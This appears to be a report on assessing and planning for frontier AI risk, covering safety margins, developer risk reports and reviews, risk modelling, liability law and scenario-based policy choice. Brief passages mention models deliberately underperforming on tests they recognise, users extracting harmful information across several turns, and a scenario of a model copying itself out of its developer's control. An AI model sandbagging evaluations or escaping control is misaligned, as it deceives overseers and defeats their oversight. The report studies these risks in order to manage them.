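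Some assessors already state limits of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They concluded that, as of summer 2025, the risk of Anthropic's models acting in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models, within a specified scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a narrower window, covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March, so readers can't assume its findings hold for agents the companies adopted that summer.

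### How long a safety margin lasts

An assessor can sometimes calculate an expiry date. Say a developer judges that an AI agent would become dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a skilled human 48 hours, and that its best model manages 12 hours. The safety margin M is the ratio of the two, which is 4. If ability doubles every d months, it reaches the dangerous level after t months, when 2^(t/d) equals M. Taking logarithms gives

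t = d × log₂(M)

A margin of 4 lasts for two doublings, which is 14 months if ability doubles every 7 months and 7 months if it doubles every 3.5. The developer needs part of that time to test its new models and then strengthen its safeguards or change its plans. The table allows five months for this.

| Safety margin | Lasts, doubling every 7 months | Time left before work must start | Lasts, doubling every 3.5 months | Time left before work must start |
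|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | none (1.5 months late) |
| 4 | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 16 months | 10.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 16 | 28 months | 23 months | 14 months | 9 months |

If the doubling time halves, the margin lasts half as long, but the time left for waiting shrinks by much more than half. With a margin of 4, that time falls from nine months to two.

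The same formula gives the margin a fixed schedule requires. If a developer reassesses its models every six months and needs five months to test and respond, ability could grow for 11 months before the response takes effect. The margin must then be at least 2^(11/d), which is about 3 at the slower rate and about 9 at the faster one. A developer with a smaller margin has to reassess more often or respond faster.

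These figures apply to a developer's newest models. A model that has already been released doesn't double in ability every few months, so an assessment of it usually stays valid for longer. The assessment still goes out of date, because users build better tools around the model and attackers learn to get past its safeguards.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The margin is only as reliable as the measurement of the model's ability. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's task length was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If models become dangerous at a task length of 48 hours, the margin is a factor of 4 on the central estimate, 9 at the bottom of the interval and less than 1 at the top. If task length doubles every 7 months, the margin could last another 22 months or could already be gone. The 48-hour limit is also a judgment, and a developer that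 set it at 24 hours would have 7 months less.

Ability can also increase suddenly. A new training method that tripled it overnight would use up 1.58 doublings, or 11 of the 14 months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could then underperform on purpose, either because people had told it to or to improve its chances of release. Poor test design has a similar effect. In Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's researchers caution that results can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, and that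 a model may handle a first message well but give way by the fifth, since people extract harmful information gradually. Some tests have also become too easy. By August, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests of automated research, so those tests can't show how much more the models can do.

The formula doesn't apply to uses that nobody has tested. For example, a developer that tests one agent at a time has no measured margin for what a thousand of them might do together. Jumps, underperformance and untested uses all shorten the real margin, so d × log₂(M) is better treated as the longest anyone should wait before reassessing than as a period of guaranteed safety.

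### What the EU and the developers do now

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Developers who sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to defining tiers of risk and estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

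Signatories must also keep a safety margin to account for abilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that the tests miss, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. For each model, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. They must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report.

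This is close to what an assessment should state, but the forecasts are the weak point. Developers know more about their own plans than outsiders do, but the AI Futures Project's model did not predict METR's estimated speed-up three months ahead, and nobody has shown that developers can forecast risk tiers any better. Signatories will at least build a record of forecasts that regulators can score. At the faster doubling time, a six-month cycle is safe only for a developer that has a margin of about 9 or can respond in much less than five months.

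According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, but the company can change the policy whenever it likes. The August 2026 report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one that only its staff could use. It raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic supported the new rating with a chain of eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. This makes the rating easier to check, because a reader can ask whether it would still hold if any one claim turned out to be false.

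METR, an outside reviewer, published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. In 113 days, the length of tasks that models can complete grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every 131 days and 2.4-fold if it doubles every 89 days, the two more recent rates METR has measured. By November, Anthropic had also released two more models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

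In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

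The reason for a safety rating matters as much as the rating itself. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat more capable model with the same safeguards may be safe too. But if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, each improvement weakens the argument, and the rating stays valid only while the model's capabilities remain below that level.

A rating can also be correct but poorly supported. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, in a comment quoted by thezvi, went further and thought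 that Anthropic had passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on the day of that review, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to explain where Anthropic stood against its policy. Five days later, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Counting expected progress can give a developer time to prepare that it might not have if it waited to observe the progress. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, and a developer that wanted to avoid meeting the threshold could forecast slower progress.

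OpenAI ties its assessments more to events than to dates. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's use of safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. This makes sense because each move gives more people access and creates new ways for things to go wrong. But these reviews can miss changes that happen between stages, such as a new way to get past the safeguards, so a developer also needs reviews on fixed dates.

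### Estimating harms that have not happened yet

A high score on a test of hacking ability doesn't show how many hospitals will suffer cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that such scores are inputs to a risk estimate and that developers too often treat them as the estimate itself. It defines a risk model as a scenario that traces each step from hazard to harm, combined with estimates of how likely and how damaging each step is.

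If 1,000 people a year try to use a model to attack hospitals, 5 percent of them get past its safeguards, and 2 percent of those succeed, there will be an average of one successful attack a year. If each successful attack costs $10 million, the average annual cost is also $10 million. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Change | Successful attacks a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
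| None | 1 | $10 million |
| The model becomes four times as good at the attack | 4 | $40 million |
| People who get past the safeguards are more skilled, and 10 percent succeed | 5 | $50 million |
| The safeguards stop working | 20 | $200 million |

In this made-up case, the developer should check its safeguards more often than it retests the model. If the people who get past the safeguards are also the more skilled attackers, the steps depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to overlook this dependence. They also warn against replacing a risk model with a safety case, since a safety case doesn't aim to cover everything that might go wrong.

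Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries combine probabilities like these with firm guarantees against the worst events. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but concede that such guarantees are hard to give at present, because a model's behavior comes from training rather than from a designer's blueprint.

A risk model can include only scenarios that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called "dark speculation" to find more of them. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process so that, over time, they imagine more of the possible catastrophes.

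The precedent for dark speculation is a US government scheme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, insurers had to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium going off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. They estimated the damage to property, the lost business and the medical claims of workers in the area. The exercise covered only the losses if the bomb went off, which insurers can work out from the buildings and people nearby. Dark speculation also requires underwriters to estimate the probability of each event, and they have far less information for that.

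Using a mathematical model that makes assumptions about what the work costs, Carpenter and colleagues show that the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. They want the writers and underwriters to be independent of each other, and they expect detailed stories to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. Detail can also mislead. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely a deadly flood was anywhere in North America, and another how likely a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first event includes the second. Underwriters would need to guard against this error, and nobody could check most of their probabilities against outcomes for a long time.

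AI can help with the first step, listing what might happen. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested this with the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people write a new technology at the centre of a page and repeatedly ask what would happen next. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini play six participants with attitudes from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". They ran the exercise 30 times for each of four technologies: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Each run had three rounds of consequences.

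An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the subject. Removing benefits and duplicates left 27 to 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public made their own wheels, some with AI help. The experts found 7 to 17 risks per subject without AI help and 23 to 32 with it. Members of the public found 14 to 20 without it.

Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 103 of 110 AI-generated risks to be systemic, meaning the risks could affect society at large. For people working without AI, the share judged systemic ranged from 12 to 100 percent but was mostly below half. The experts who made wheels tended to name risks that the raters thought were less systemic but more likely.

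The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The researchers had instructed it to describe systemic consequences in the last round, and different experts rated the two sets of risks. The ratings also measure only how plausible people find the consequences, since nobody yet knows which will happen. The list was also incomplete. Seven specialists who reviewed the risks for the toy, the griefbot and the app added 19 more, including the risk that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would ever hear of it. The AI had almost stopped producing new risks after about 20 runs, so a list may stop growing only because the model is repeating itself.

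An assessor could use such a list to develop initial scenarios and then build risk models for the most serious ones. The assessor would then be less likely to miss an important harm, but still couldn't tell how much the assessment leaves out.

### What can the law expect people to foresee?

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that the definition largely ignores harm that emerges when systems affect each other. For instance, a power cut can bring down the internet, which can cause more power cuts. If AI systems ran the water supply used to cool other AI systems' data centres, a fault could spread in a similar way. An assessor who examined each system separately might find nothing wrong.

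Kolt and colleagues would resolve the evidence dilemma by letting regulators act on incomplete information, such as the interim results of a safety test, when damage could spread quickly. Their criticism of the definition is a little too strong, because the definition also covers a model's wide reach and effects that spread through the businesses that build on it. A developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular chain of failures.

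Defenders of the foreseeability standard can reply that people must be able to know what the law requires when they act. If developers faced penalties for harms nobody could have foreseen, they could comply only by releasing nothing, and the threat of a penalty would not help them choose precautions.

Whether a risk counts as foreseeable also depends on how hard people are expected to look for it. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and hot metal from welding set it alight. The owner of a burnt wharf sued the company operating the ship and lost in 1961, because the judges found the company could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. In 1966 the owners of other ships damaged in the same fire won against the same company. The judges in that case had different evidence and decided that a competent engineer would have known there was a small risk of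 fire, and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

A standard like the one in the second case can cover some emergent harms. If consequence mapping takes few resources and competent developers use it, a developer that skipped it can't easily claim that a harm on other developers' lists was unforeseeable. Without such a rule, developers would have a reason not to look for harms, since any they found would count as foreseeable.

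Compensation can work differently from penalties. Since 1985, EU law has let people injured by defective products claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. In most member states, however, the maker can escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, so much of the same problem remains for harms from new technology.

Kolt and colleagues prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules, because no rule can anticipate every contingency. They accept that the AI Act doesn't specify what information would lead the EU to add a use to its high-risk list. This gives regulators room to respond to surprises, but it makes a developer's duties harder to know in advance. If the duty is instead to search for new harms, report incidents and repeat the assessment by a set date, the developer knows what it has to do and a regulator can check whether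 it did. The developer may still not find an emergent harm in time.

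## How can one choose a policy without a trustworthy probability?

A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI can't wait for forecasters to agree on the chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't always need a precise probability to choose between policies. Planners can describe several ways the future might go, estimate how each policy would do in each one, and look for a policy with results they could accept in all of them. Companies and governments have worked this way since the 1970s, at first by writing stories about these futures and later by using computers as well.

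### Scenarios as tests for plans

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for someone to test a plan against it. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland worked there on scenarios for how the oil business might change. Most executives assumed that oil would never run short. In late 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

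Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that companies' forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that large errors became more common after that. He thought the early success made forecasts dangerous, because managers learned to rely on them and the forecasts failed when conditions changed. A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. A manager can ask what the company would do if the oil price tripled, and discover that it would go bankrupt, without knowing how likely that price rise is. Harvard Business Review (2013) also notes that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction.

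Scenario planning's reputation is probably stronger than the evidence for it. Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them. But this is the company's account of its own success, and nobody knows what its executives would have sold without the scenarios. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on how scenario planning works in practice and called for more research on a broader evidence base.

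Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possible paths for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They wrote the paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Path | What the most advanced AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
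| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, within limits that people set |
| Progress accelerates | Nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, including pursuing broad goals and revising them |

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four paths, because they think the evidence can't support any. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like "slows" or "continues", but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The four paths aren't meant to be a complete list, and they can combine: AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, for example. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and "stalls" means that AI stays at roughly the level it had reached by then. AI has since passed that level, so anyone using the four paths now should start the stall from a higher point.

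These paths differ only in what AI can do. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also varies who controls AI, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how it affects jobs and how far countries cooperate. Progress slows in two of its five scenarios. Security measures contain most of the harm in "Slow Burn" but struggle to do so in "Open Frontier", where AI causes significant disruption even though it is no more capable than in "Slow Burn". So a policy's results could vary a great deal even within the OECD's "slows" path.

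The Government Office for Science built its original scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the ones that made no sense, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. Departments across government tested policies against these five scenarios, but the office had to replace them within three years because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

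### Choosing from a table of losses

Suppose a government is comparing three policies: light rules, strict rules, and staged rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable. The table shows invented losses on a scale from 0 to 100. They include the harm AI does and the benefits people miss because of the rules.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
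| Staged rules | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Strict rules | 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 |

No policy is best on every path, so the government needs a rule for choosing between them.

Worst-case choice means picking the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100, 50 and 30, so the government would choose strict rules. This method ignores everything except each policy's worst outcome. Staged rules lose 50 under acceleration but no more than 20 on the other paths. If strict rules lost 49 on every path, the government would still choose them over staged rules, even if acceleration were extremely unlikely.

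Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available on the same path. A policy's regret is its loss minus the best policy's loss. If AI accelerates, the smallest possible loss is 30, so light rules, with a loss of 100, have a regret of 70.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Staged rules | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
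| Strict rules | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The government would choose staged rules, which have the smallest maximum regret. But adding a policy that the government would reject can change this choice. Say a minister proposes a complete ban on advanced AI, with losses of 60 on the first three paths and 5 if AI accelerates. The ban has a maximum regret of 60, so the government won't choose it. But the ban lowers the smallest possible loss under acceleration to 5, which raises the maximum regret of staged rules from 20 to 45, while that of strict rules stays at 30. The government would then switch to strict rules, even though the losses from the three original policies haven't changed.

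Under robust satisficing, the government sets the largest loss it is willing to accept and chooses the policy that stays within that limit on the most paths. With a limit of 20, staged rules are acceptable on three paths, light rules on two and strict rules on one. With a limit of 30, strict rules are acceptable on all four. With a limit of 5, light rules do best. The choice therefore depends heavily on the limit, which may be arbitrary. The method also treats a loss one point over the limit the same as a loss 70 points over.

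### When a rough probability is enough

All three rules avoid probabilities, but throwing away a rough one can be wasteful. Let p be the probability that AI progress accelerates, and suppose the other three paths are equally likely. The expected losses are then

light rules: 11.7 + 88.3p

staged rules: 13.3 + 36.7p

strict rules: 25 + 5p

Light rules have the lowest expected loss if p is below about 3 percent, strict rules if p is above about 37 percent, and staged rules if p is in between. A forecaster who says 5 percent and one who says 35 percent disagree by a factor of seven, but both should choose staged rules.

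This helps only if the probabilities people disagree over all fall inside the range. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who accepts those figures should lean towards strict rules, while someone who thinks acceleration by 2030 has a 10 percent chance should prefer staged rules. The two would still have to argue about the probability.

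Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, measures how wrong a best estimate could be before a policy's loss became unacceptable. Suppose the best estimate of p is 10 percent and the government will accept an expected loss of up to 25. Light rules stay within that limit until p reaches 15 percent, and staged rules until it reaches 32 percent. Strict rules already exceed it slightly at 10 percent. Staged rules therefore tolerate the largest error in the estimate.

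The weakness of info-gap analysis is that it depends on its starting estimate. If nobody has good reason to believe the 10 percent, the right figure might be 60 percent, which is beyond the error of 22 percentage points that staged rules can withstand. The method works better when the estimate is rough but probably not far off.

### Robust Decision Making

A person can compare three policies on four paths with pencil and paper. But ten uncertain factors with only three possible values each give 59,049 futures. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, uses computers to search through that many or more. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argue that a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. They look instead for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives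 across many plausible futures. The method has five steps:

1. Planners list the policies they could adopt, the uncertain factors they can't control and the measures people would use to judge the results. They also build one or more models of how these are related.
2. A computer runs every policy through hundreds to millions of futures.
3. The planners find the futures in which a promising policy does much worse than the alternatives, and work out what those futures have in common.
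4. They change the policy to deal with that weakness.
5. They run the comparison again, and repeat until they have a policy whose remaining failures they are willing to risk.

The computer calculates chains of consequences that are too long for people to track, and it searches for counterexamples to plans that people have grown attached to. People propose the policies, interpret the failures and think of repairs.

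Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. They first tested fixed near-term policies, including keeping to the present course, slightly speeding up environmental measures and making a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried setting environmental targets and adjusting policy each year to meet them, and searched for the future in which this approach did worst. They settled on a version with a "safety valve" that limits how much society must spend to reach the targets. It did well across a wide range of futures, judged by four sets of values.

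RAND experts standing in for stakeholders then invented surprises that broke with current trends, and the researchers tested the policy against those too. It still failed in a few futures. Lempert and colleagues ended by describing the bet a government would make if it chose not to prepare for those futures. They did not offer the policy as practical advice, because their model was too simple and no real stakeholders had taken part.

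The same kind of repair works for staged rules in the invented table, which have their largest regret, 20, if AI accelerates. If the government could add a team of trained inspectors with emergency powers, and this changed the losses to 12, 12, 22 and 38, the largest regret would fall to 12. It would now occur if AI stalls, so the next step would be to look for a cheaper team.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied Robust Decision Making to AI policy. The study ran 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation through thousands of simulated futures and compared their effects on income growth and inequality. All of the best packages strongly encouraged improvements to processes that machines already perform. Whether a government should also encourage automating work that people now do depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation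 spreads by itself.

This result is useful because it separates a policy that looks good under many assumptions from one that depends on facts nobody knows yet. But all the futures came from one economic model, and growth and inequality are poor indicators of the risk of catastrophe. A government would also have to tell the two kinds of automation apart in real companies, and Sytsma leaves developing better ways to measure the difference to future research.

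Applications to AI safety are harder to find. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests building a shared model that policy groups could adapt to test their plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal acknowledges that groups relying on the same model might all make the same mistake, which is less likely when they plan separately.

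### How the answers depend on the inputs

Robustness across a list of futures is of little use if the list omits the one that happens. Suppose the government had overlooked a fifth path, on which strict rules drive developers to a country with no rules. If the losses on that path were 40 for light rules, 50 for staged rules and 90 for strict rules, including it would change the worst-case choice from strict rules to staged ones. Inventing surprises, as Lempert and colleagues did, makes such omissions less likely. It can't help with outcomes that no participant imagines, and running a million futures instead of four doesn't help if the model leaves out the same possibility every time.

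The losses are also judgments. If staged rules lost 65 instead of 50 under acceleration, their largest regret would be 35, and minimax regret would lead to strict rules. Staged rules would have the lowest expected loss for probabilities between about 5 and 25 percent, instead of between 3 and 37 percent. Some of these judgments are about facts, such as how much damage a capable system could do before inspectors stopped it, and others are about values, such as how to weigh a delayed medicine against a small reduction in the risk of disaster. Planners can repeat the analysis with different losses to see whether the choice changes, but if it does, the analysis can't settle which losses are right.

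A choice of policy can also depend on probabilities that no one has stated. The range of 3 to 37 percent depends on the assumption that the other three paths are equally likely. If stalling were the only alternative to acceleration, staged rules would be best when the probability of acceleration was between 17 and 50 percent. If continued progress were the only alternative, strict rules would have the lowest expected loss at any probability above zero.

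Even the number of scenarios can affect the choice of policy. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop whose participants worked with two futures for 2030, one slow and one fast. A reader who treated every scenario in a set as equally likely would give the fastest one a 50 percent chance in the workshop's set, 25 percent in the OECD's and 20 percent in the British government's. Using the losses in the table and splitting the remaining probability equally among the other paths, that reader would choose strict rules with the workshop's set and staged rules with either of the others. The three sets define fast progress differently and none includes probabilities, but readers may assume equal ones without noticing.

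Computer simulations have the same problem. Sytsma measures robustness partly by the share of simulated futures in which a package achieves the desired result, which depends on how many futures of each kind the model generates. An analyst can reduce the problem by using the simulations to learn in which futures a policy fails rather than how often. But someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgment of probability.

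The approach still has some use despite these objections. A decision based on a single forecast also depends on an incomplete list of outcomes and on judgments about losses, and it needs a probability that may be badly wrong. Writing out the table at least lets critics change one number and see whether the choice changes.

### What planners recommend for AI

In RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of preparing for one predicted date. They compare this with defence planning. Military planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they plan for one anyway. For AI, Sarma and colleagues would concentrate on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation.

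Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives from those that depend on the timing. A government would benefit from technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it arrives late. They want governments to state openly which timeline their policies assume.

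For security, one recommendation is to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do far more harm than developing tests for it too early. This reasoning is close to minimax regret. It is convincing for testing, which is fairly cheap, but less so for expensive restrictions, which may also do a lot of harm if imposed too early.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, is worth investing in whether AI turns out well or badly. Measures like these are popular partly because they avoid the hardest choices. A government that has hired experts and built a testing centre still has to decide how strict its rules should be, and the best policy for one future can be the worst for another.

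A related difficulty came up at the July workshop, where 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations looked for economic policies worth starting in 2026 whichever future came about. Proposals that gained support included expanding unemployment insurance and training more people through community colleges and apprenticeships. But according to Partnership on AI, many participants were uneasy that these measures might not be enough for the disruption in the fast future. Those discussing global effects also tended to see training as more useful in the slow future than in the fast one. Planners need to check how much a policy helps in each scenario, because one that helps in all of them can still be far too weak in the one where most is at stake.

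Organisations can prepare together even if they disagree about how likely a scenario is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that plans based on a forecast lead to deadlock when people can't agree on the forecast, and to overconfidence when they rely on a wrong one. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. In one, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to make itself more capable. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do in that case and what resources they would commit. A regulator could then spot gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to act.

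Companies have reason to resist filing a plan, because it limits their freedom and reveals the trade-offs they are prepared to make. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and making companies post bonds that they lose if they don't act as promised. Even a well-designed plan is useful only if someone recognises in time that the scenario it covers has begun.

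## How can a plan correct itself as events unfold?

Planners who prepare for several futures need a way to tell which one is happening. This takes less foresight than predicting the whole future, because they can make short forecasts and keep updating them. A yacht takes about three weeks to cross the Atlantic, which is longer than detailed weather forecasts stay useful. But if the crew can see a storm four days ahead and need two days to sail out of its path, they can download a new forecast every morning and change course when necessary. Engineers run some chemical plants in a similar way. A computer plans the next few hours, carries out only the first few minutes of the plan, measures the result and plans again.

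The crew would be in trouble if it could see storms only a day ahead, or if it had too little food for a detour. Planners likewise need a warning early enough to act on and options that are still open when it comes.

### Planning from assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. It starts with an existing plan and asks what has to stay true for the plan to work. Planners then take five steps:

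1. They list the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. They pick out the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. They choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening.
4. They define shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if they would welcome it).
5. They define hedging actions, which prepare them for the failure in case it happens anyway.

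In this report, a signpost is an indicator that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which a planned response starts. Dewar and colleagues use "signpost" for both.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and the forecast is a signpost. It also assumes that an unreliable car will start. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend theirs is a hedging action.

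Some actions can wait until a signpost changes. To identify them, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time to complete it. Without a warning, it can wait only if people could complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Planners should consider taking all other actions now.

Good signposts are easier to find for technology than for politics. At an Army workshop, one group imagined a future in which enemies could defeat America's long-range weapons. The group could watch for demonstrations of the necessary technology, which come a fairly predictable time before armies start using it. Another group imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not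 clearly show that the UN had taken over that role.

Shell had more success with a political signpost, at least according to its former planner Peter Schwartz. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the Troll field off Norway. The plan assumed high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners listed signs that the Soviet Union might open up, including the people who might lead the change. These people included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev made his chief economic adviser in 1985. But Schwartz published the story after the events, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell acted on what it saw.

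There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had finished considering that assumption. Dewar admits that the surprises planners have avoided are hard to count.

### Pathways on the Thames

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues extended this kind of planning to long sequences of decisions in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each possible measure, planners identify the conditions under which it would stop meeting its target. They then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of which measures could follow it and which choices would close off others. A dyke that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise becomes inadequate once the sea rises further, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110, so planners can know the condition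 without knowing the date. The Dutch government uses the approach in its Delta Programme for flood protection and fresh water.

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works in much the same way. When the Environment Agency published it in 2012, it expected the sea to rise about 90 centimetres by 2100 but could not rule out 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case at once would have been very expensive, so the agency chose to maintain and gradually raise the existing defences, and to decide later whether to improve the Thames Barrier or build a new one. It watches ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set a 2040 deadline for deciding on the barrier's future, so that the work could be complete by 2070.

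The trigger has to come well before the defences fail:

trigger level = failure level − (rate of rise × time needed to respond)

Suppose the defences would fail after a further rise of 60 centimetres and a new barrier takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, planners must start building by the time it has risen 45 centimetres, or 30 centimetres if it rises 10 millimetres a year.

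London's flood planners have advantages that AI policymakers lack. Tide gauges measure the sea accurately, its average level changes slowly, and no rival city gains by letting the sea rise. AI ability can grow several-fold within a year, so the same calculation leaves policymakers far less time.

### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate the value of leaving the barrier decision until later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than a simple comparison of expected gains suggests.

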